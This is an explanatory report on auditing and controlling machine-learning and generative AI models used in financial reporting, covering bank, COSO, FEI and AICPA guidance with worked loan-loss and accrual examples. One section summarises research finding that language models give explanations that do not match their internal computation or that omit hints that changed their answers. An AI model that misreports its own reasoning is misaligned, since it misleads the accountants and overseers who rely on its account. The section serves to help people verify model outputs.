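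Other bodies have moved faster than the PCAOB, though they cannot amend its standards. COSO published guidance on AI in 2026, and in October the American Institute of CPAs, the main US professional body for accountants, published a practice aid for auditors (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The Institute advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting, and to consider how the difference between AI and standard automation affects the risk. An auditor who follows this advice would ask whether a program learns from data before deciding to test it only once.

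## Bank guidance on validating models whose logic cannot be read

PwC's spreadsheet procedure relies on a second person who can read the formulas. In the US bank regulators' approach, reviewers also judge a model by comparing its estimates with later results and with other models, which can work even when nobody can follow the calculation. The current guidance, from April 2026, covers machine-learning models that forecast loan losses but not language models.

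### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Model risk is the chance of harm from a faulty model, or from a sound model used for the wrong purpose. The agencies asked banks to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its output with actual results. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

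The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling.

The revision gives banks more freedom. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* instead bases the timing on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and what data the bank has. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if it tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. The agencies also state that the quality of a validation depends on its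 rigour rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. JPMorgan's case partly supports this, since an independent group approved its faulty risk model in 2012. But reviewers who reported to the traders would have found it even harder to resist the pressure to hurry.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank may need it if it uses many complex models.

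### Which tools the guidance covers

The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The new definition adds the word "complex" and drops "mathematical". It also excludes simple arithmetic, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which acts by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

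| Tool used at a bank | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that subtracts bills from the value of completed work | No, because it does simple arithmetic |
| Software robot that looks up accounts in a table | No, because it follows fixed rules |
| Value-at-risk model that runs in a spreadsheet | Yes, because it applies statistical theory |
| Machine-learning forecast of loan losses | Yes |
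| Language model that estimates an accrual from contracts | No, because it is generative AI |

The exclusion therefore depends on what a spreadsheet calculates, and a bank cannot exclude a complex statistical model by building it in Excel. The definition is harder to apply to a machine-learning model that assigns invoices to accounts, because the model produces a category and the definition refers to "quantitative estimates". But the model may calculate a probability for each account before choosing one, so a cautious bank would probably treat it as covered.

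The agencies still expected banks to control the excluded tools, and wrote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the revision, they also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request would ask for comments but would not set rules. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), it was still only planned on 9 July. There was no public sign of it by early December.

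Bank supervisors have begun to fill the gap in other ways. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

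On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI and follows a recent executive order. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. OCC (2026) suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure and their freedom to act, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

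The framework also covers varying answers and continuous vendor updates, the two features of hosted language models that fit spreadsheet controls worst. When a system has either feature, banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their model reviews, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm adds that monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. Like the April guidance, the framework imposes no requirements on banks.

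### What remains for section 404

All of this guidance is for banks. A manufacturer that forecasts its accruals with machine learning can borrow the methods, but no bank examiner will check whether it uses them. Section 404 has no such gaps, because it applies to the manufacturer too, and to a listed bank's spreadsheets and language models if they feed its accounts.

Even for models that the guidance covers, a bank cannot assume that good model risk management satisfies section 404. The agencies name errors in financial statements as one harm that models can cause, but they measure a model's importance by its purpose and its effect on business decisions. Investors care about the size of a possible misstatement. A model that influences no lending decision may still produce a large number in the accounts. Management also has to assess its controls as of year-end, so a thorough validation in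 March is not enough if nobody reviewed the model's output in December.

*Governing Innovation* (Bhatt, 2025), a teaching case on Google's Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 controls for machine learning in financial systems, sets out how a company can design IT controls for uses such as risk modelling and forecasting, and align them with its ICFR. These controls are a sensible place to begin, because a company that does not control access to a model and changes to it cannot know which version produced a figure. However, they cannot by themselves show that a forecast is accurate, since an authorised data scientist can follow every step of the approval process and still put a poor model into use.

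### Why logic inspection fails

Suppose a bank holds $4 billion of car loans on 31 December. US accounting rules require it to estimate the losses it expects over the remaining life of the loans and deduct this amount, called the allowance, from the loans' value on the balance sheet. A machine-learning model estimates the allowance at $100 million.

The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies four yes-or-no tests to a loan, such as whether the borrower's debts exceed 37% of income, and the results determine which of its 16 numbers the tree returns. The model adds the 500 returned numbers to predict the loan's loss rate. A reviewer with access to the file can look at all 8,000 numbers in the trees.

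It is hard to tell whether any of these numbers is wrong. In the earlier warranty example, the colleague could spot the wrong rows because she knew which months the formula should average. But no loan contract or accounting policy specifies what the ninth number in tree 212 should be. In a common type of model, each tree corrects errors left by the trees before it, so the number has no meaning apart from the others. A reviewer could spend weeks reading the file and still not know whether $100 million is a reasonable allowance.

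Whether a model's logic can be read is partly a matter of degree. If the bank used a simple regression with six inputs, a reviewer could see that higher unemployment reduced the predicted losses and object that this made no sense. Language models are at the other extreme, with billions of fitted numbers that vendors often keep secret. Where a readable model forecasts almost as well as an unreadable one, it is probably the better choice for a reported figure.

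The agencies accept that a theoretical review is sometimes impractical. For such models, the Federal Reserve guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Benchmarking here means comparing two models' answers, and is unrelated to the audit rule of the same name for unchanged controls. Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. If a loan has a predicted loss rate of 9%, they might attribute three percentage points to the borrower's credit score. They can help reviewers notice an input that should not matter, but because they describe what the model does, they cannot establish that 9% is correct.

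### Why a language model's reasons are weak evidence

Asking a language model to explain its answers may not solve this problem. An accountant might ask a model how it arrived at an accrual and receive a neat list of steps in ordinary English, but research from 2025 gives good reason not to treat that list as a record of the calculation.

The example closest to accounting is a simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

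A model's explanation can also leave out what determined its answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so an accountant should not take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

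A finance department can easily supply such a hint by accident. If the files include last quarter's accrual of $2.2 million, the model may produce a similar figure and then justify it from the contracts. A controller reading the explanation would think the model had made a fresh estimate. To test for this, the company can remove last quarter's figure, run the model again several times, and check whether the estimates change by more than they usually vary.

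Models differ a good deal in how far their stated reasons can be trusted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. That low rate is encouraging, but it does not show that the model's stated reasons are complete, since the same model usually failed to mention the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

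All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. An accountant still can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is accurate, but can use it as a list of claims to check. If the model writes that a contractor finished a $300,000 job on 28 March, someone can look for the contract and the completion notice. If the model writes a spreadsheet or a short program to calculate the accrual, a second person can inspect the formulas in the usual way, because those formulas produce the number.

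### Comparing the loan-loss forecast with results

The bank cannot read its loan-loss model, but it can compare the model's estimate with the amount borrowers eventually fail to repay. These car loans have about four years to run, however, and a large bank must file its annual report within 60 days of year-end.

Suppose the model predicts 600 defaults in January and February, at an average loss of $10,000, or $6 million in total, but the bank has 690 defaults and loses $6.9 million. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the number would typically vary by about 24 (the square root of 600), so an excess of 90 is very unlikely to be chance. But borrowers share the same economy, and one factory closure can cause many defaults at once.

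Even if the excess is real, the bank cannot tell from it what the allowance should have been. If losses stay 15% above the forecast for four years, they will reach $115 million, and the allowance is $15 million too low. If the same borrowers are just defaulting earlier than expected, $100 million may be about right. When the bank files its report, it has seen losses equal to only 7% of the amount it is trying to estimate.

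To get more evidence before the filing, the bank can test the model on old portfolios. A data scientist fits the model using only the information available at an earlier date, forecasts the losses on the loans the bank held then, and compares the forecast with the actual losses. Later data would reveal some of the losses the model is meant to forecast. Suppose the bank does this for two portfolios whose final losses are now known.

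| Portfolio date | Forecast losses | Actual losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ago | $80 million | $62 million | $18 million too high |
| Four years ago | $70 million | $91 million | $21 million too low |
| Both together | $150 million | $153 million | $3 million too low |

The total is off by only 2%, but neither forecast was good. Investors receive a separate set of accounts each year, so an overstatement in one year does not make up for an understatement in the next. The bank should therefore set its tolerance for each year, and for each important type of loan, before it sees the results.

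It can also find out where the $21 million shortfall came from. The model uses an unemployment forecast, which turned out to be too low. When the data scientist replaces this forecast with the actual unemployment rate, the model predicts losses of $88 million instead of $70 million. So $18 million of the shortfall came from the unemployment forecast and $3 million from everything else. This is useful because the forecast is a single number. A committee can compare it with outside forecasts every quarter and record why it chose that figure, without knowing anything about decision trees.

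An estimate can differ from the outcome without being an accounting error. If the bank properly used the information available in December and the economy then worsened, it records the additional loss in the later period. If it left out 5,000 loans or ignored facts it already had, it made an error and may have to correct the earlier accounts. Outcome testing measures the difference but doesn't show whether an error caused it, so the bank needs to keep the data, assumptions and model version it used at the time.

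### Challenger models, sensitivity tests and limits on use

The bank can check its model without waiting for losses by comparing it with a second model, known as a challenger. A simple challenger can be enough. The bank's is a spreadsheet that divides the loans into three groups by credit score and multiplies each loan's balance by its group's average past loss rate.

| Loan group | Balance | Past loss rate | Challenger's estimate | Learned model's estimate |
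|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit scores | $2.5 billion | 1% | $25 million | $24 million |
| Middle scores | $1.0 billion | 3% | $30 million | $29 million |
| Low scores | $0.5 billion | 12% | $60 million | $47 million |
| Total | $4.0 billion | | $115 million | $100 million |

Nearly all of the $15 million difference is in loans to borrowers with low scores, so a reviewer knows where to investigate. The learned model may still be right, since a better model ought to disagree with a crude average somewhere. Because the challenger is an ordinary workbook, the bank can also lock its formulas and have a second person read them. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than it seems if both took their balances from the same incomplete list of loans.

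A sensitivity test changes an input and checks whether the output responds sensibly. For example, a reviewer lowers every borrower's credit score by 20 points and runs the model again. Total predicted losses rise from $100 million to $109 million, as expected, but predicted losses in the low-score group fall from $47 million to $45 million.

The loan officers can explain this. For years the bank lent to borrowers with the very lowest scores only if they paid a large deposit on the car. Those loans lost less money than others in the group. Deposit size is not one of the model's inputs, so the model learned that very low scores meant smaller losses. This pattern held for the old loans, so using it would have improved the model's results in a test on old portfolios. But last summer the bank dropped the deposit requirement, and it has since made $100 million of loans to which the pattern does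 not apply.

The reviewer caught this problem because they had a clear expectation about credit scores. Sensitivity tests are less useful for inputs where nobody knows what to expect, and changing one input at a time can create combinations that no real loan would have. The tests also check the direction of a model's response more easily than its size.

The bank can now stop using the model for the $100 million of loans without deposits and apply the past loss rate of 12% to them, which gives expected losses of $12 million. If the model had predicted losses on these loans at the group's average rate of 9.4%, or $9.4 million, the change adds $2.6 million to the allowance. Even 12% may be too low, since the past rate includes loans with deposits. Bankers call such an adjustment an overlay, and the April guidance mentions overlays as one response when a model no longer performs as expected.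 Staff often calculate overlays in a spreadsheet, and a senior manager who wants a certain profit can influence an overlay more easily than the model's 8,000 fitted numbers. So the bank still needs the spreadsheet controls it had before it adopted the model.

Limits on a model's use work only if the bank enforces them, which it could do by programming the system to reject loans without deposits or by having staff compare new types of loan with the model's approved uses every quarter. The agencies expect banks to do much of the same testing on a vendor's model, even though the vendor may withhold the code, data and method. Outcome tests and challenger models suit vendor models well because they require only the model's outputs.

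### How auditors test an estimate

The current version of AS 2501, the PCAOB's standard on accounting estimates, applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020. It gives auditors three approaches, which they can combine: testing the company's process for making the estimate, developing their own estimate for comparison, and examining evidence from events after the date of the estimate.

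Testing the company's process means evaluating its method, data and significant assumptions. For the car loans, the auditor can check that the list of loans is complete, trace a sample of credit scores to their source and assess the unemployment forecast. The method is harder to evaluate because a learned model contains thousands of relationships that nobody chose, whereas an accountant who chooses a 12% loss rate can defend that assumption. The auditor would have to rely largely on the bank's own validation work, and would have little to test if the bank had done none.

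An auditor who makes an independent estimate does not need to understand the model. Suppose the auditor uses other data and finds that any allowance between $95 million and $125 million would be reasonable. The bank's original figure of $100 million is within this range. But if an error of $10 million would matter to investors, a range of $30 million is too wide to give much assurance. AS 2501 requires the range to include only reasonable outcomes that the evidence supports, so the auditor should try to narrow it.

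Later events provide the best evidence when they come soon enough. Contractors' invoices can confirm most of the manufacturer's maintenance accrual within weeks, but two months of defaults provide very little evidence about the car loan estimate. The auditor must also consider whether a later event reflects conditions at year-end. If a company announces in February that it will close a factory, the resulting defaults do not show that the December estimate was unreasonable.

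These approaches are for auditing the figure. To give an opinion on ICFR, the auditor also has to test the bank's own comparisons, for instance by checking that someone competent investigated the difference in the low-score loans rather than just signing the report.

### The insurance-loss study

The best-known evidence that machine learning can improve accounting estimates comes from insurance. When a driver has an accident in December, the insurer may not know the full cost for years, so it reports an estimate. US insurers file tables with state regulators showing how their estimates and payments for each year's accidents changed over the following decade. Researchers can use these to check old estimates against actual payments at many companies, which is seldom possible for other items in the accounts.

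Ding, Lev, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning improves accounting estimates*, used these data to predict losses in five lines of insurance, including car liability and workers' compensation. They trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks. In four of the five lines, the machine learning predictions were more accurate than the estimates managers had reported.

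The result is a good argument for using such models, but the study compared them with managers who did not always try to be accurate. Insurers can set aside too much in good years and too little in bad ones to make profits look steady. Some of the models' advantage may come from avoiding this deliberate smoothing. Investors benefit either way, but a company whose estimates are already unbiased might gain less than the study suggests.

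The result is also little help in judging whether a particular insurer's model is reliable this year. The study covers many companies and years, but a single insurer has only a few completed years of its own data. The final cost of an accident may take ten years to emerge, so the most complete training data are also the oldest. If courts have since started awarding larger damages, the model will underestimate recent claims, and the insurer may not have proof until several annual reports later. A challenger model that gives more weight to recent settlements could provide an earlier warning.

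An auditor could use a similar model to produce the independent estimate that AS 2501 allows, but it is less certain that auditors would act on that estimate. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis, Joe and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate, telling some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those told it came from AI proposed smaller adjustments to management's figure. The difference was larger when management's inputs were relatively objective. Some caution is reasonable if auditors cannot see how the system works, but they often cannot see all of a specialist's reasoning either. A firm could help auditors judge each source by showing how close its past estimates came to the actual results.

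## The 2026 COSO and FEI guidance on AI in financial reporting

The bank regulators left language models out of their April 2026 guidance, but two bodies that advise companies of every kind published guidance on AI the same year. COSO's came out in February, and Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, followed in June. Both documents keep parts of the 2004 spreadsheet procedure but replace the steps that depend on reading formulas with ways to test the results.

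### How many finance departments use AI

Most large finance departments now use AI for something. KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,013 senior finance leaders in 20 countries in March. Of these, 38% said their finance function was deploying AI and 37% said it was scaling AI up, so 75% were actively using it. For generative AI alone, the total was 64%. The overall figure was 30% in 2024, but the comparison is rough because KPMG changed the scope of its questions. The 2026 figure is also somewhat high because 58% of the respondents worked in technology or financial services, where adoption is most advanced.

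Other surveys show a different trend. The research firm Gartner (2025) found that 59% of finance functions used AI in mid-2025, barely up from 58% a year earlier. *AI Forecasting Jumps Among CFOs, But ROI Remains Elusive* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that Protiviti put the figure at 77%, with forecasting the most common use. Yet in its advice to controllers for 2026, Gartner wrote that only 4% of finance teams had moved beyond pilots, which is compatible with KPMG's 75% only if the two firms count very differently. In KPMG's survey, 64% reported better forecasts, while Gartner (2026) found forecasting among the lowest-rated uses.

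These surveys do not show how many companies use a model to produce a number in their financial statements, because they count a sales forecast used only for planning the same as an accrual recorded in the ledger.

Companies' controls over AI are less advanced than their use of it. Only 42% of KPMG's respondents strongly agreed that they could produce audit evidence about their AI efficiently and without disruption. In spring 2026, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) asked audit partners about their largest clients. Nearly 90% called the client's AI governance "developing" or "early stage", according to CAQ's *Audit Partners See Companies Moving Forward with Greater Intent* (2026). Only 6% called it advanced, according to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means*. About a quarter of the partners named poor documentation of models, assumptions and decision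 logic as one of the most significant control problems.

KPMG argues that the benefits of good controls exceed their cost. Among companies that could produce audit evidence, 33% reported a significant reduction in errors, against 6% of those that could not. But the second group had only 66 companies, so the 6% is about four. Well-run finance departments may also keep better records and make fewer errors without one causing the other. KPMG sells the assurance services it recommends.

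### Legal standing and scope of COSO's guidance

On 23 February 2026, COSO released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), which goes through the 2013 framework principle by principle. Emett wrote it with four co-authors from universities, the accounting firm EY and Meta. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that the guidance is not a new framework or an update of the old one, and that it does not set required controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* also warns against treating it as a rulebook. The guidance therefore has the same legal standing as PwC's spreadsheet paper.

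The guidance covers generative AI, including agents. Emett writes that the principles often apply to other kinds of AI, but the guidance does not address those kinds explicitly. A manufacturer that uses machine learning to predict its accruals therefore has no guidance written for its case and has to draw on guidance from COSO and the bank regulators.

COSO advises companies to ask first whether they need generative AI, because fixed rules or older machine learning may be more reliable for some tasks. If they do need it, COSO advises them to classify each use by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be useful. The guidance describes eight types of use and gives an example of a failure for each.

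| What the AI system does | What goes wrong in COSO's example |
|---|---|
| Extracts data from documents | It misreads a new contract template and records "no discount" |
| Transforms and combines data | A carrier changes its data format, and fuel surcharges drop out of cost reports |
| Processes and reconciles transactions | A wrong currency setting produces false exceptions and delays the close by two days |
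| Runs multi-step workflows | A wrong tag sends control-testing work to a junior employee |
| Forecasts and makes judgements | Old payment terms distort a cash forecast |
| Monitors activity | It misses duplicate suppliers entered in a different currency format |
| Retrieves and summarises information | A data feed stops updating, and summaries omit a competitor's new product |
| Assists staff through chat | A draft shareholder letter includes unpublished forecasts |

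Most of these failures begin with changed or outdated data, or with a wrong setting. Staff could prevent many of them by comparing the data with its source, as they would for a spreadsheet.

One system often uses several of these capabilities in a row. KPMG warns that a company can miss errors between steps if it checks each capability separately, so the company should also review the process from end to end. For example, a model might correctly extract €100,000 from an invoice, and the next step might correctly add it to a list of dollar amounts without converting it.

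### The inventory in 2004 and 2026

Like PwC, COSO wants an inventory, and its fields reflect what can go wrong with a model.

| | PwC's spreadsheet inventory, 2004 | COSO's AI inventory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Spreadsheets that support significant financial reporting | Current and planned uses of generative AI |
| Purpose | What the spreadsheet does | Objective and capability type |
| Importance | Financial amounts calculated | A rating of how critical the use is |
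| Owner | The department that built it | An assigned owner |
| Data | No field | Data sources, and links to other systems |
| Technology | No field | The model, and where it runs |
| Changes | How often and how extensively people change it | Version and change log |

The new inventory shows more clearly what a figure depends on, so if a vendor withdraws a model, the company can look up every use of it. But COSO's inventory has no fields for the amount or the financial statement line affected, probably because the guidance also covers operations and legal compliance. A finance department should add them, or it will not know whether a use rated "moderate" involves $50,000 or $50 million. Deloitte recommends linking each use to the business process and key controls it affects, including spreadsheet controls. That link is important because a model's output often passes through a spreadsheet before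 it reaches the ledger.

COSO goes further on ownership than the 2004 advice. It recommends that every tool have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls, and who has the authority to change it. The company should also record who is responsible for the prompts and for the documents the model draws on. But the sample inventory entry, for a tool that reads invoices, lists the owner as "AP Ops", the accounts payable team, rather than a person. PwC's inventory had the same weakness, and a company that copies the example may again have no specific person who can explain the tool.

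Naming an owner for a model works only if that person has the skill to question it. A third of the audit partners in the CAQ's survey cited insufficient expertise as a leading problem with AI controls at their largest client. An owner also has limited authority over a hosted model.

### Prompts and settings as controlled items

COSO treats prompts as configurations that need a version history, an approval process and a way to restore the previous version. It treats the connections through which a model fetches documents the same way, as well as the thresholds that determine when the model may act without a person. Where the stakes are high, the company should keep enough records to reconstruct a result, including the prompt, the output, the model version and its settings.

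Emett gives the example of a system that matches transactions and posts a match automatically only if its confidence score is above a tested threshold. Several people have to approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of postings afterwards. These controls are sensible because lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% means changing only one number, but it may send hundreds more entries to the ledger without anyone looking at them first.

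These rules work best for changes the company makes itself. For a vendor's changes, COSO suggests that companies require notice or independently check the updated model. In one of its cases, a vendor's update made text-recognition software less accurate, and the company restored the earlier version within 24 hours of noticing. But the company monitored the software quarterly, so the faulty update could have been in use for almost three months by then.

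### AI that is missing from the inventory

Staff use of unapproved AI tools, known as shadow AI, makes the inventory incomplete. BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use* summarises a February 2026 Protiviti survey of 345 executives, directors and IT leaders. Besides the 47% in the title, 65% reported problems with systems deployed without proper oversight. The survey covers whole companies, so finance departments may do better or worse.

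An unlisted spreadsheet leaves a file that an auditor can find, but an accountant who pastes contracts into a chatbot may leave only a typed number, such as $2.2 million, in an approved workbook with locked formulas and an up-to-date log. COSO recommends periodic scans and surveys to find such uses. A network scan can show visits to well-known AI services but will miss those made on a personal phone, and surveys depend on staff admitting what they did.

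Starting from the ledger may work better. A reviewer can ask for the calculation and source documents behind each material entry. If the preparer cannot show where a $2.2 million figure came from, the company has found a problem, whether a chatbot produced the figure or someone guessed it. Input control already requires this kind of check.

Vendors create a different gap when they add AI to software the company already owns. CAQ's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) calls this "invisible AI" and warns that it could influence companies' reporting through ERP systems, the software that runs the ledger, purchasing and other core records. Suppose a vendor's routine update replaces the fixed rule in a payment program with a learned model. Nobody at the company decided to adopt AI, so nobody adds the model to the inventory. The IT department may approve the update like any other, and the auditor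 may keep relying on a test of the old rule.

Deloitte extends the concern to outside firms that process a company's transactions, such as payroll providers. The company can ask these firms and its software vendors to disclose new AI features before switching them on, though a small company may have little power to insist.

### When a company relies on AI

For section 404, a company also has to know when AI has become part of a control. COSO says that management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or working.

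In the guidance's example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output, the company still relies on the AI. The company does not rely on the AI if it only suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and records the result. A company that relies on the AI must meet stricter requirements for evidence. It must document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough records to support the control.

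The phrase "or a sample" is the weak point. Suppose the AI suggests 2,000 matches, and an accountant repeats 25 of them and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, up to 11% of the matches, or more than 200 entries, could be wrong. She has little evidence for the 1,975 she did not check apart from the AI's output. A cautious company would treat this as reliance on the AI unless the sample was large enough to support the conclusion by itself.

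The definition concerns evidence about controls, so a company can report a figure produced by a model without any reliance in this sense. If a language model estimates an accrual and an accountant independently calculates it from the contracts, the accountant's calculation is the control. The company then needs less evidence about the model, but it also saves less work.

### FEI's four ways to test outcomes

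FEI is one of COSO's five sponsoring organisations. Its committee of corporate controllers and chief accounting officers, mostly from very large companies, wrote *AI Framework: Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* with input from academics. The committee's members know how a quarterly close works, but they also have an interest in standards their own departments can meet. The paper costs $195 and is not legal advice.

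FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains that the framework focuses on outcomes because companies can test them even when they cannot inspect a system's logic. It covers both AI that is part of an accounting process and AI that acts as a control.

FEI offers four methods, which companies can combine:

- In human review, people check or approve outputs at chosen points in the process.
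- Performance testing compares the system's outputs with known correct answers for a prepared set of cases.
- Multi-model validation compares the system with an independent challenger model.
- Data analytics tracks outputs over time for unusual values and trends.

COSO's guidance had already listed these four in February, along with a review by an outside party. Banks have long used versions of the second and third to validate their models. FEI's contribution is to apply them to section 404 and to advise on which AI systems the assessment covers and how to handle unusual results.

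### COSO's missed accrual under each method

In one of COSO's cases, "The Vanishing Accrual", a company used generative AI to accrue expenses automatically from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the accrual still needed each month. Staff discovered the omission when they compared the month's expenses with what they expected. The error prolonged the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month.

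COSO gives no amounts and does not explain why the model failed, so suppose a supplier does $300,000 of work a month and bills for each month by the 10th of the next. After billing for January, it switches to quarterly bills, and the first, for February to April, will arrive on 10 May. When no bill arrives in March, the model treats the work as having stopped. On 31 March it should accrue $600,000 for February and March, but it accrues nothing. It accrues the correct amounts for 400 other suppliers, so the total accrual is $19.4 million instead of $20.0 million.

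**Human review** would catch the error only if the reviewer started from the company's active contracts and checked whether each one has an accrual. A reviewer who instead checks the accruals against their contracts will find no mistakes, whether they check 59 or all 400, because the missing supplier is not among them. Reviewing only the cases that the model flags as uncertain would not help either, since it has flagged none. Even a reviewer who starts from the contracts might overlook the gap, and experiments have measured how often people miss errors of this sort.

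**Performance testing** would catch this problem only if someone had thought of the situation in advance. The model could pass every test if the cases came from last year's accounts and every supplier had kept to its usual schedule. COSO recommends including unusual cases, and a change in billing frequency is easy to simulate. A tester removes two monthly bills from a supplier's history, leaves the contract active, and checks whether the model still accrues the cost. Many companies would add this test only after an incident like this one.

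The real bill would also reveal the mistake, but too late to be useful, because it is due on 10 May, the last day for a larger company to file its quarterly report.

**Multi-model validation** would work if the second model used different data. Another language model that saw the same invoice history might well draw the same conclusion, and the company would take their agreement as reassurance. COSO also allows a simple fixed calculation as the challenger. A workbook that multiplies each active contract's monthly fee by the number of unbilled months would show $600,000 for this supplier, where the AI showed nothing. The workbook is less sophisticated than a second AI model but much better for this purpose because it uses the contracts.

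**Data analytics** is closest to what caught the error in COSO's case. The level of detail is crucial because the missing $600,000 is only 3% of the total, so an alert for changes of more than 5% in total accruals would probably miss it. A comparison by supplier would show a fall from $300,000 in February to zero. Some suppliers do finish their work each month, so the company will also get false alarms that someone has to investigate.

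The company in COSO's example later added alerts for changes in billing patterns, variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation, and a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close. An alert for any bill ten days overdue would have appeared on 20 March, in time to correct the quarter. The logic review is less certain to help, because the prompt and settings that the controller can read had not changed since the model worked properly.

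An outside expert's validation of the model would probably have missed the problem, since it arose from one supplier's new billing arrangement. If the company could add only one check, it should probably compare the model's list with active contracts every month. That check needs no knowledge of how the model works, and PwC could have recommended it for a spreadsheet in 2004.

### What counts as a control failure

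COSO and FEI agree that the existing framework is still sound. FEI says the problem is a lack of specific advice, because the framework and the Act were not written with AI in mind. But COSO suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may need to change. Generative AI will always make some mistakes, so companies may have to set acceptable ranges for measures such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of classing each result as a pass or fail.

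This would change less for section 404 than it seems to. The PCAOB already accepts some exceptions, and a company's own tolerances cannot relax the test for a material weakness. The company would also need a tolerance in dollars, since a model with a low error rate can still get the largest contracts wrong. Some of the problems COSO measures, such as data leakage, are good reasons to worry about a model but are little evidence of whether the accounts are right.

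COSO suggests confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs as evidence that a system works, but KPMG replies that a company has to validate these too. For instance, staff might check 200 matches that a model rated at 95% confidence or higher and find 20 of them wrong. The scores imply an error rate of at most 5%, but the actual rate is about 10%, so a company that used the scores to decide which matches to post would post too many wrong ones.

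In the accrual example, a dashboard that compared each listed accrual with the later bill would show 400 correct out of 400 but would leave out the $600,000. COSO partly accepts this point, warning that AI monitoring systems themselves need monitoring, but it also promotes using generative AI to check generative AI. That can be worthwhile when there is too much output for people to check, provided someone regularly tests the checking AI against cases with known answers.

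KPMG also advises companies not to treat every AI problem as purely technical. If staff rewrite a prompt or add an alert after a mistake, they should ask whether the mistake revealed a control deficiency. In COSO's case, the variance analysis caught the omission, which counts in the company's favour. But the three new controls suggest that the original design was inadequate, and management would have to judge how large an error could have gone undetected.

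### The AICPA's practice aid for auditors

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) published a practice aid for auditors in October 2026. One part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting, and another covers auditors' own use of it. According to Bacudo, the aid treats data quality as important in deciding whether an auditor can rely on an AI system. The qualities it lists include completeness and diversity, which means that the data should cover enough different situations. Data covering only suppliers with regular monthly bills, for example, would not be diverse enough.

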